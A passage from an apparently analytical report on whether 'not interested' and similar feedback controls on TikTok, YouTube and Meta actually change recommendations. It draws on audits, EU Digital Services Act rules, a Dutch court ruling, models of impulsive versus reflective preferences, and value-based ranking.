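Flagging seems to give some protection against a later relapse, but this doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok keeps using the flags for long. At the rates in the cooking test, an account that has been flagging would see about 10 cooking videos in its next 200, while one that has been skipping would see 32, giving it about three times as many chances to start watching again. Relapses were least common for betting, perhaps because TikTok has fewer betting videos to show, although fitness videos were just as rare in the feeds of accounts with no history. With only five runs per topic, the difference between topics could also be chance.

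Press coverage of the audit made the "Not Interested" button look worse than the audit's results justify. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* opens with the claim that unwanted topics "may begin popping up again within minutes after stopping". But the accounts where the topic returned had also begun watching it again, which the article mentions only further down. The paper's abstract can be misread the same way, because it describes feeds filling up again "once accounts cease to indicate disinterest". No account in the audit stopped flagging and then ignored the topic, so the results don't show whether a flag wears off by itself. TikTok did not respond to the news site's request for comment.

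The relapses still matter for anyone who objects to their own habits. Someone trying to give up gambling might flag betting videos for a week, watch a few on a bad evening and then find many more of them in the feed. TikTok's system appears, at least sometimes, to treat the bad evening as a change of mind, even though the week of flags suggests it was a lapse.

### Two verdicts on YouTube

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers for *Does this button work?*, written by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky in 2022. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, "not interested" or "don't recommend channel", or removed the video from the watch history. In a control group, it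 sent nothing.

The researchers measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones a volunteer had rejected. Compared with the control group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent. A dislike prevented 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent. Mozilla concluded that none of the controls worked well.

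For these figures, research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a video a volunteer had rejected with one YouTube later recommended to them. They concentrated on pairs that a computer model had flagged as likely to be similar. Tubefilter (2022) gives the underlying rates: 39 per cent of pairs were too similar in the control group, 35 per cent after a dislike or "not interested", 28 per cent after removal from the history and 22 per cent after "don't recommend channel". Tubefilter mistakenly describes the 39 per cent as a share of participants, but Mozilla was counting pairs of videos.

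Similar videos were much rarer among recommendations as a whole, making up about 2.3 per cent in the control group, according to *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter of Mozilla's report on the experiment. If the two options had the same proportional effect across all recommendations, "not interested" would reduce this to about 2 per cent and "don't recommend channel" to about 1.3 per cent. The first change would be very hard for a volunteer to notice.

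The button to stop YouTube from recommending a channel didn't always work. In the control group, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1 per cent among people who had used the button. Some of those people may have later watched the channel after finding it through a search, but Mozilla thought it unlikely that this explained every case.

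The effect of the controls didn't change significantly between the first week and more than four weeks later, so the experiment doesn't support the belief, held by many volunteers, that flags wear off. "Eventually it always comes back," one told Mozilla. Recommendations similar to the flagged videos became rarer over time, probably because YouTube's estimate of what people like and the supply of popular videos both change. The flags seem to have been weak from the start, which would feel much the same as wearing off to someone who kept seeing the videos.

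One volunteer's case is close to an ethical objection. Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* reports that the volunteer asked YouTube in January not to recommend videos like one of a cow trembling in pain. In March YouTube recommended "There Was Pressure Building in This Hoof", with another graphic picture of a cow's leg. The button gave the volunteer no way to explain the objection. If the volunteer couldn't bear to look at injuries, the flag had failed, but if the objection was to cruelty, the second video may have been acceptable, since its title suggests that somebody was treating the animal.

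Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), of the University of Michigan, came to a much more favourable view of "not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. In August 2022, they ran 139 scripted accounts, each of which watched 40 videos from one of four groups of channels: the far-right "Alt-Right", militant atheists, the American political left or the American political right. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2 to 20 per cent for the Alt-Right and from 11 to 37 per cent for atheism. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic. Those using "not interested" tapped it on a recommended video from the topic whenever the homepage showed one, and otherwise refreshed the page.

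"Not interested" worked best, cutting a topic's share of homepage recommendations by an average of 88 per cent. It removed Alt-Right videos from the homepage and cut atheism from 42 to 2 per cent, the political right from 26 to 2 per cent and the political left from 28 to 10 per cent. The samples are small. Each percentage comes from five accounts with ten recommendations each, so 2 per cent is a single video. But all four topics' shares fell, while in the accounts that took no action the topic's share rose by about a third.

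| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in topic's share of homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for a video already watched, 30% for a recommended one |

### Why the results differ

The two studies rank the controls in nearly opposite order, and much of the disagreement probably comes from how often people flag. The scripts in the Michigan study repeated the same action 40 times in a row, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose, on any video that annoyed them. A button that does almost nothing when tapped once can still have a large effect when tapped repeatedly. If each tap on "not interested" removed 11 per cent of the similar videos that remained, 18 taps would remove 88 per cent of the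 original number, though YouTube's system surely doesn't work that neatly.

The calculation fails for "don't recommend channel". Forty taps on that button removed the flagged channels almost completely, but YouTube filled much of the gap with other channels on the same topic, which still made up between 16 and 24 per cent of the homepage, depending on the topic. "Not interested" reduced those as well. The channel button therefore suits someone who can't stand one presenter, while "not interested" suits someone who objects to a whole kind of video and is willing to keep tapping.

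A volunteer might also reject a video of the war in Ukraine and click on another one an hour later, which a script never does. Because Mozilla assigned the groups at random, such mixed signals shouldn't have favoured one control over another, but they could have weakened the measured effect of all of them. Liu and colleagues also point out that Mozilla's volunteers could still use YouTube's own buttons. Volunteers in the control group who did so would have improved their recommendations, making the other groups' improvement look smaller.

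The studies also used different definitions of similarity. Mozilla's assistants judged pairs of videos. One published example of a bad recommendation pairs two clips from the same Fox News presenter, one about the Canadian prime minister and the other about transgender people. Whether the second was unwanted depends on whether the volunteer was tired of the presenter or of Canadian politics. The Michigan researchers labelled whole channels instead, so a music video from an Alt-Right channel would count as Alt-Right, and a science channel's occasional video about atheism would not count as atheist. Mozilla's definition can't fully explain why the channel button did best. It could have favoured that button, since two videos from one channel are often alike, but the button also did best when Mozilla looked only at pairs from different channels.

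Finally, the Michigan accounts lasted less than six hours on average, so their results show what determined flagging can achieve in a few hours, but not how the homepage would have looked a month later. Mozilla followed people for months. Its disappointing figures are probably the better guide for most users, who flag occasionally and keep watching all sorts of things.

Across the studies, flags had more effect on the homepage than on the recommendations beside a playing video. In the Michigan study, no action significantly reduced the topic in those recommendations. YouTube may choose them mainly to match the current video, which would explain the result. But someone who opens one upsetting video can then expect more beside it, however often they have objected.

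YouTube rejected Mozilla's conclusions. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, said the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". She said the controls don't remove whole subjects or viewpoints because doing so could harm viewers, for example by putting them in echo chambers. According to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022), she added that people can block a particular video or channel. YouTube also said users in its own surveys were generally satisfied with their recommendations.

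YouTube's objection is partly fair. Mozilla measured the buttons against a promise YouTube says it never made, and it would be bad design for one tap to remove every video about a war. But the objection doesn't explain why blocked channels still appeared, and it is hard to reconcile with the Michigan results, in which 40 taps removed most of a political viewpoint from the homepage. It also treats all topics as if they were opinions, when hiding videos of injured cows, for example, would hardly put someone in an echo chamber.

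Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and estimated that 44 per cent of YouTube users had never heard of the "not interested" button. About 65 per cent had never heard of "don't recommend channel", yet people who had used it rated it the most effective control, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for "not interested". Perhaps they rated it highly because they could easily see that a familiar channel had disappeared.

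Mozilla found that people gave more feedback when the controls were easier to use. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. People who had the button sent about 80 pieces of feedback for every 1,000 videos they watched, compared with 37 for people who didn't. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active volunteers made the data noisy. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rate was 50 with the button and 23 without it, which was a clear difference. The button did not significantly change how much people watched, so YouTube could collect far more objections with little apparent effect on viewing.

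### What European law requires

The main European rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main factors that determine their recommendations. Platforms that offer more than one way of ordering content must let users switch between them at any time, through a control that is easy to find. Article 38 requires very large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to work out what someone is like.

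Neither article specifies what tapping "not interested" must do. A feed without profiling lets users escape personalisation, so it gives them little help in correcting it. Someone who enjoys recommendations about running but wants none that glamorise starvation needs a system that learns more about them, because a feed without profiling will ignore their objections along with their tastes.

Article 25 of the Act, which bans deceptive design, may apply more directly to flags. Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads or manipulates users, and is therefore illegal. That may be right in principle, but his audit would be weak evidence against TikTok because the button reduced the unwanted topic in every run, and the topic came back only on accounts that had started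 watching it again.

The rules for children go much further. In guidelines published in the EU's Official Journal in October 2025, the European Commission (2025) advises platforms to prioritise what minors say they want over what their behaviour suggests, and to use signals such as viewing time and clicks only after checking that this is in the child's best interests. The explicit signals to prioritise include surveys, chosen topics, reports and feedback such as "Show me less", "Hide this" and "This makes me feel uncomfortable". That last phrase is closer to a moral or emotional reason than anything in the standard menus for adults.

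Under the same guidelines, this feedback should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations. When a child reports or hides something, platforms should permanently remove it from that child's recommendations and show less content like it. Children should also be able to reset their feeds "completely and permanently". The guidelines don't specify what should happen when a teenager flags extreme diets and then watches them again, as the relapsing accounts on TikTok did with their topics. But if explicit signals take priority, the earlier flags should outweigh a few later views.

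The guidelines also cover public objections, at least where children are concerned. Platforms should take steps to keep minors from repeatedly seeing recommendations that promote dieting, glorify mental illness or encourage dangerous acts. This includes content that users have reported but no moderator has checked yet. By reporting a diet video, a teacher could then help protect teenagers before the company decides whether the video breaks a rule, which she can't do with a "not interested" button.

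These guidelines are not binding. According to Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission will still use them to judge whether a platform meets its legal duty to protect children, but following them doesn't guarantee compliance. There are no similar guidelines for adults. As of July 2026, the Commission had not officially interpreted the duty in Article 27 to let users choose, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often people give explicit feedback or change their recommendation settings, so it may still be working out what to ask for.

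On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (summarised in Golunova (2025), *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Meta already offered a feed without profiling, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that the company hid it behind a logo and removed direct access to messages for people who chose it. Facebook and Instagram also switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice until they changed it themselves, and to make the option easy to reach.

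Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them by 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling, although about 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least the middle of March. An appeal court upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. For now the order covers only the Netherlands.

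The ruling concerns the choice between two feeds, so it doesn't directly help someone who keeps flagging the same kind of video, but part of its reasoning might. In the passages Fabbri quotes, the judges objected to making people choose "again and again" because it leads to "choice fatigue" and undermines their autonomy. Threads users could make much the same complaint about having to keep renewing a request, since a "Dear Algo" post works for only three days. Their case would be harder to win, because the court relied on the wording of Article 27, which is about choosing a recommender system as a whole.

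### What the official auditors checked

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed a general assurance standard and used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and observing procedures.

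YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the user's options and concluded that the options had an influence, but they did not report how large it was. By that standard, a control that removed only one unwanted video in a hundred would pass. Mozilla's experiment and the Michigan study had already measured the effects of YouTube's controls and shown how much those effects could vary.

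The auditors of Facebook and Instagram wrote that the choice of feed was "directly and easily accessible". About a year later, the Amsterdam court found that on several pages of both apps it wasn't. Meta may have changed the apps by then, and the court had a complaint that identified particular pages. Even so, it takes less than a minute to check whether an app keeps a chosen setting after it is closed, and ordinary users would care about that. The audit reports for the two apps were also nearly identical, even though people use Facebook and Instagram quite differently.

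KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it could not get enough evidence to determine whether the options had changed recommendations properly throughout the period because it couldn't assess every change TikTok had made to its systems. It therefore gave TikTok a negative conclusion, while YouTube got a positive one based on claims without published figures. Platforms pay their auditors, so auditors have an awkward incentive not to admit what they don't know when doing so gives the client a worse result.

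Solarova and colleagues recommend using test accounts, so that auditors can observe what a recommender does without relying on the company's description, which can be wrong. In earlier research they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never written a comment. Solarova and colleagues specialise in this sort of testing, and they could read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential ones may contain better evidence. But the annual reports would be far more useful if they included an audit like the TikTok one, and a regulator could ask for this.

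### From a measured drop to a satisfied user

An audit with copied accounts is good at establishing cause, because the accounts differ only in what they do after being copied. It can also estimate the size of the effect, which the official audits left out. In the TikTok cooking test, about 10 in every 200 videos were still about cooking after flagging, compared with 61 without it. Even an effect this large may disappoint users and lead them to conclude that the button is broken, because they still see videos they asked not to see and have no copied account for comparison.

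Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what real users expect, so their results don't discredit people who say that "not interested" did nothing for them. Those people may also have flagged less consistently than the scripted accounts did, or liked and shared related videos. But a real person might find a new interest, which the scripted accounts never did, and that could push the old topic out faster.

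How much users should expect from flagging also depends on why they object. Flagging brought the cooking accounts back to roughly the level of an account with no history, which is fine for somebody bored with recipes. With the same reduction, a recovering gambler would still get about three betting videos in every 200, and each of them could do harm. For that person, an audit would do better to report how long an account can go without seeing the topic, rather than a 90 per cent fall.

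All three studies measured topics, channels or overall similarity, so none tested whether a recommender can learn a moral distinction. Researchers could test this with the same method by copying an account that watches fitness videos, using one copy to flag only videos that promote starvation, and seeing whether those videos disappear faster than videos about running. If both declined at the same rate, the system would have treated an objection to videos promoting starvation as an objection to fitness videos in general.

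Outside researchers find it harder to test whether a flag protects other people, partly for ethical reasons. Kaplan and colleagues avoided liking videos, commenting or following anyone, to limit their effect on TikTok's recommendations. Liu and colleagues calculated that their scripts had given any one video at most three negative responses, and deleted the responses afterwards so that no creator would lose viewers. If an audit had enough accounts flag a video to change what strangers saw, it would be hard to distinguish from an attack on the video's creator.

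## What a flag can reveal in theory

When someone taps "not interested", a recommender has to infer why they objected, how much other content the objection covers and how long it should last, because a single tap doesn't settle any of these. Audits measure how much a feed changes after a flag, while theory can show the most any system could learn from one.

### Learning from taps and from silence

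Suppose 1,000 people see a post that troubles 200 of them. Of those 200, 2 per cent flag it, producing four flags. Of the other 800, 0.5 per cent flag it for unrelated reasons, such as boredom or an accidental tap, producing another four. Before anyone flags the post, any given viewer has a 20 per cent chance of being troubled. That chance rises to 50 per cent for a viewer who flags it and falls to 19.8 per cent (196 in 992) for one who doesn't.

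A flag is therefore fairly strong evidence, but silence is almost none. A system that treats silence as consent would count 992 people as happy with the post and be wrong about 196 of them, missing 49 troubled viewers for every one it detected.

Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, note that a viewer who doesn't flag a post may approve of it, not know that they are supposed to flag it, doubt that flagging would make a difference, or find it offensive but still think it should stay up. Skipping a post is hardly clearer, since it can reflect disinterest, inattention or the circumstances, as *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) points out.

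Getting more people to use the button helps less than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues report in their review of industry practice that one platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold, by methods such as showing a control on every item. If both groups in the example flagged ten times as often, there would be 80 flags, but still only half would come from troubled viewers. A viewer who did not flag the post would still have a 17.4 per cent chance of being troubled by it. A random survey works better because it reaches viewers who don't flag. If the platform asked 100 viewers and all answered honestly, about 20 would say the post troubled them, five times the number of troubled viewers who originally flagged it.

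Repeated flags from one person can also establish that the person dislikes something, but not why. A second flag on a similar post makes an accidental flag unlikely, but someone bored with diet videos will flag the next one as readily as someone who finds them dangerous. Treating each flag as independent evidence would therefore overstate the chance that the person is troubled, raising it from 50 per cent after one flag to 80 per cent after two and 94 per cent after three.

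### How far an objection reaches

A system can easily misjudge how much an objection covers, as with the diet video that five people flagged for different reasons. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly dislikes horror films because of the jump scares but enjoys psychological horror. A system that receives only the dislikes may stop recommending horror altogether.

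A recommender system may never discover that it has interpreted an objection too broadly, because it stops showing films the user would have enjoyed and nothing prompts the user to correct it. When the interpretation is too narrow, the user sees more of what they objected to and can flag it again. A cautious engineer might therefore start with a narrow interpretation and widen it with each flag. This is reasonable for jump scares, but someone recovering from an eating disorder would have to watch several more diet videos before the system learned what to avoid.

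A tap provides even less information about duration. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A system can't easily tell them apart from what the user watches next, because people can't show renewed interest in a topic by watching videos they are no longer shown. Showing an occasional video as a test would only mildly annoy a viewer who was bored with the topic, but it could harm someone in recovery.

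### The impulsive and the reflective self

The usual way to fill these gaps is to look at behaviour, on the assumption that people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions this assumption with an example. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach.

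Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person actually wants. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each post, the user carries on automatically if the post appealed to the impulsive self, and the reflective self gets to decide whether to leave only if it didn't. A session therefore has two parts: the posts the user wanted, and the extra ones they saw after they'd had enough. On average:

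benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here v is the value of a post that the reflective self wants, and W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere. After each post, q is the chance that the reflective self still wants another, and p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Posts that the user views only because the impulsive self carried on add no benefit, and each takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

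Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a company tries out some changes to its feed:

| Feed | q | p | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six posts to nine. One cuts the user's benefit from 4 to 1 and the other raises it to 7, but a company that measured only session length would consider them equally good. If it kept making the original feed more moreish, sessions would grow to ten posts and the benefit would fall to zero. Beyond that, the user would stop opening the app. This could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

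The company in this model wants to make its users happy but fails because it mistakes what they do for what they want. Longer use can still be a good sign, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it is close to ideal when no content is very hard to put down and all of it has about the same value. To find out which kind of content it has, a company could ask people after a session how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down.

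*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) adds a button to a similar model. The reflective self decides whether to open each recommended item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm favours tempting items because people stay with them longer. A user can steer it towards more rewarding items by refusing the tempting ones, but misses any enjoyment they would have brought. If other users' tastes push the algorithm strongly towards tempting items, refusing is worthwhile only for a user who plans far enough ahead. If a rewarding item is worth 10 to that user and a tempting one is worth 8, this means planning more than 10 / (10 − 8), or five, recommendations ahead.

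Now suppose the user can click a button that does nothing except show disinterest. If users stay with tempting items twice as long and clicking takes 1 unit of effort, they need to plan only three and a half recommendations ahead. The click shows the algorithm what kind of user they are, so they no longer have to refuse every tempting item to show it. The advantage shrinks as clicking takes more effort, which is an argument against hiding the button in a menu. However, Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how each kind of user behaves, including when they click, whereas real systems have to work that out from very few clicks.

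### Trusting behaviour or trusting statements

There is still a good case for trusting behaviour. It is easier to ask for more documentaries than to spend an hour watching one. People may ask for whatever makes them look good, and they comment on only a small part of what they see. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, when Netflix still sent out DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. A service that recommended only what its customers said they admired might leave them with nothing they felt like watching.

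Experiments also give some support to treating behaviour as evidence of what benefits users. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that feeds ranked by predicted engagement typically have 1 to 9 per cent more daily users in the long run than chronological ones. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so coming back is better evidence of benefit than staying a long time. But it doesn't show how much people benefit, because they come back as long as they gain anything. The users in the table would return to all three feeds.

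People also don't necessarily choose better content when a company asks them. According to Cunningham, they often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", and they like material that companies consider sensitive more than the companies had hoped. The misinformation ratings are a problem because people can't object to a falsehood they believe, but when users like sensitive material, they may just disagree with the company.

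These arguments are weaker against flags than against other statements. A user who flags something gives up similar content. Most flags are private, so users have little reason to make them for show, although public "Dear Algo" posts are an exception. The *Lawrence of Arabia* problem mostly disappears too, because a platform can show less of something without any further effort from the user, whereas a request to see more achieves nothing unless the user then watches it.

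The complaint that statements cover too little does apply to flags. A handful of flags will cover far less than a list of interests, and even those lists leave a lot out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found that 77 per cent of 698 news readers had listed the category they read most, but that the lists missed much of the rest of what they read.

The main argument for trusting what users say is that their behaviour shows what they paid attention to but not why. Trattner notes that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Behavioural data also over-represent quick, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). Behaviour is a seriously flawed guide to ethical objections, because someone may watch a cruel video to the end in order to report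 it.

A ranking change can even have opposite effects on behaviour in the short and long term, so a company that relies on the first few weeks of data can make the wrong decision. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time fell by 0.5 per cent in three weeks, then recovered and was higher than in the comparison group after three months.

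What people say they want, like what they choose, is partly impulsive. Anwar and colleagues assume that temptation affects both ratings and choices, but that people give more weight to an item's lasting value when they rate it. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for value and 2 for temptation, and a gossip show scores 3 and 9. Someone who gives value 30 per cent of the weight when choosing, and temptation the rest, will watch the gossip show, by 7.2 to 3.8. If they give value 70 per cent when rating, they will rate the documentary higher, by 6.2 to 4.8. The assumption seems plausible for film ratings, but people can tap "not interested" in a second, while angry, so a flag may be less reflective than a rating.

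A considered request can also be harmful. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask whether a platform should refuse someone's request for dieting videos if it can infer that they have an eating disorder. A platform that always obeyed its users would show that person the videos.

Still, flags seem to carry useful information that engagement misses. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. When it used taps on the "X" and similar feedback to predict dislikes, and ranked posts accordingly, its survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3 per cent and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. Predicted taps on "Show less" did badly in Meta's tests of Shape Your Feed. Both results make sense if predicted dislikes are better at finding posts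 that many people regret seeing than posts that one particular person objects to.

Flags can also help a system interpret users' other behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) assumed that Twitter users didn't value posts on which they had clicked "See less often". Their model used this assumption to estimate how strongly other actions suggested that a user valued a post. It ranked a retweet above a reply and a reply above a click. Using both kinds of evidence seems better than choosing one, because there is enough behaviour to cover posts that nobody comments on, and the few deliberate objections can correct what the system infers from it.

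### When people act against their own instructions

Users' instructions are difficult to combine with signals from their behavior when the two conflict. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests for it. The results are reassuring, but the illness keeps appearing in the feed. Some apps now let the reader ask them to stop showing it, and Trattner asks what should happen if the reader later opens another article about it. Meta says only that Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals.

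A recommender could always follow the user's most recent signal. The feed would then keep up with changing tastes with no effort from the user, which is fine for someone who was tired of cookery videos in March and likes them again in June. But an impulse could also override a considered decision. Suppose someone asks for no more betting videos, and a month later there is a 5 per cent chance that they have changed their mind. If they are shown a betting video, the chance that they watch it is 90 per cent if they have changed their mind and 20 per cent if they haven't. If they do watch it, the chance that they have changed their mind is still only about 19 per cent, so bringing the topic back would be a mistake about four times out of five. A second view would raise the figure to about 52 per cent if it were independent of the first, but two views on the same bad evening probably have the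 same cause. The accounts that relapsed in the TikTok audit show how quickly a topic can return when a system gives recent views this much weight.

If the instruction takes precedence until the user withdraws it, the gambler is reliably protected, but old instructions pile up. Someone who blocked videos about pregnancy after a miscarriage may want them two years later and not remember why they never appear. The rule also makes any misunderstanding permanent, so a person who objected to jump scares could lose horror films for good. A system that follows this rule therefore needs a list of current instructions that shows how it interpreted each one and lets the user change it.

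The system could also ask again whenever a user's behaviour conflicts with their instructions. This avoids guessing, but it takes up the user's time, and the question can bring back an unwelcome subject. If the app asks a gambler about betting videos just after they have watched three, their answer is likely to reflect impulse, so asking the next morning would be fairer.

Asking again also requires deciding what to do about people who don't answer. *Tired of Recommendation Engines* (Heer, 2026) criticises Instagram for turning suggested posts back on after thirty days unless the user snoozes them again. Instagram is in effect treating silence as a withdrawal of the instruction, but silence is very weak evidence of anything. Leaving the instruction in place would be the safer default.

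Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to behaviour. This is sensible because the people who most need an instruction to hold are often those most likely to act against it. The app must offer both options and label them clearly, because a single "not interested" button doesn't indicate which one the user meant.

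### Why adding up objections is not a public judgement

Counting personal objections wouldn't tell a company what the public finds unacceptable, even if every flag were honest, because people mostly flag what they personally dislike. If 300 people are tired of a dance craze and ten notice that a video teaches a dangerous way to fast, a simple count makes the dance craze look thirty times worse. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often get significantly different answers when they ask "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

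Some people flag content on behalf of others. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study, found that many of them want to keep shared spaces clean. But the number of flags doesn't show which came from them and which came from people who were bored.

The number of flags also depends on who sees the post. In the earlier example, 1,000 viewers produced eight flags. If the recommender shows the same post to 1,000 of the author's fans and it troubles only 20 of them, it will get about five flags, although it is just as harmful. The people it harms may not see it. Stray and colleagues include non-users among those whose values should matter, but a non-user, such as a child whose classmates copy a cruel prank from a post, cannot flag it.

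Public objections can be wrong even when they are sincere and numerous. Crawford and Gillespie describe how Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Critics pointed out that kisses between men and women attracted no such complaints, and Facebook restored the picture and apologised. The flags accurately showed that some people objected, but even more flags could not have shown whether the objection was a good reason to hide the picture from everyone else.

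Flags are also one-sided, since users have no button for saying that disturbing content should stay up. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, a woman shot by Iranian forces during protests in 2009, because its staff judged it newsworthy. Some disagreements are deeper, as when one group flags religious videos as hate speech and another flags political videos as blasphemy. If a platform decided these cases by counting flags, the group that flagged more would win.

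Companies can improve on simply counting objections by looking for those shared by people who usually disagree with each other. Facebook found that negative reactions from diverse people were a good guide to which accounts posted low-quality content. This method would probably have protected the *EastEnders* picture, if the complaints came mostly from people with similar views. However, it could also overlook harm to a small minority, because few people outside that group would recognise it.

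Crawford and Gillespie suggest letting users discuss disputed content openly, as Wikipedia's editors do, and keeping a record of the arguments. People could then defend a post as well as object to it, and change their minds when they heard why it hurt someone. These discussions have their own problems, such as Wikipedia's administrators being mostly men. The design of the process also matters. The video game *League of Legends* let frequent players judge other players' behaviour, but gave them points for voting with the majority, which rewarded them for predicting what others would think.

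## Whether stated values are captured: experiments and interviews

People who adjust a feed by values such as caring or achievement can usually tell it from the ordinary feed, but much less reliably when they change several settings. It is harder to establish whether they chose the right settings. In experiments and interviews, many people did not think of an objection until something prompted it, some used a value as a stand-in for a topic, and a few avoided flagging posts because they thought others should see them.

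### Ranking posts by value

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested value controls on posts from X. They used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that people everywhere share the same basic values but rank them differently. The current version has 19 values in four groups. Self-transcendence, or concern for others, includes caring, tolerance and the preservation of nature. Its opposite, self-enhancement, includes achievement, power and wealth. Openness to change includes independent thought and novelty, while conservation includes tradition, security and obeying rules. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

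GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads each post's text, images and links and scores the post on all 19 values. A score of 0 means that the post doesn't support the value, and scores from 1 to 6 show how strongly it does. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The system then adds everything up, much as X adds up its predicted reactions:

post's total = (weight of caring × post's caring score) + (weight of achievement × post's achievement score) + … and so on for all 19 values

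Suppose the teacher who worries about diet videos sets caring at 1, personal security at 0.5 and achievement at −0.5, and leaves the other values at 0. With some invented scores, four posts would rank like this:

| Post | Caring | Personal security | Achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's warning about extreme diets | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Cruel joke about a dieter's body | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
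| Video promoting an extreme diet | 1 | 0 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Pupil's excellent exam results | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The doctor's warning ranks far above the extreme diet video. A topic setting could hardly separate them, because both posts are about dieting. But the exam results rank last, although the teacher has nothing against them, and the cruel joke ranks above the diet video. The joke gets 0 because the labels record only support for a value. A post that contradicts caring scores the same as a post about car parts, so users can ask for more kindness but have no direct way to ask for less cruelty. This is a serious gap in a system meant to handle ethical objections, though letting the scores go below zero would fix it fairly easily.

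The researchers gave GPT-4o two scored examples. One, a post about a dead child who had been carrying a white flag, has the maximum score for caring. That score seems right, but someone who gives caring more weight in the hope of a gentler feed will get more posts like this one.

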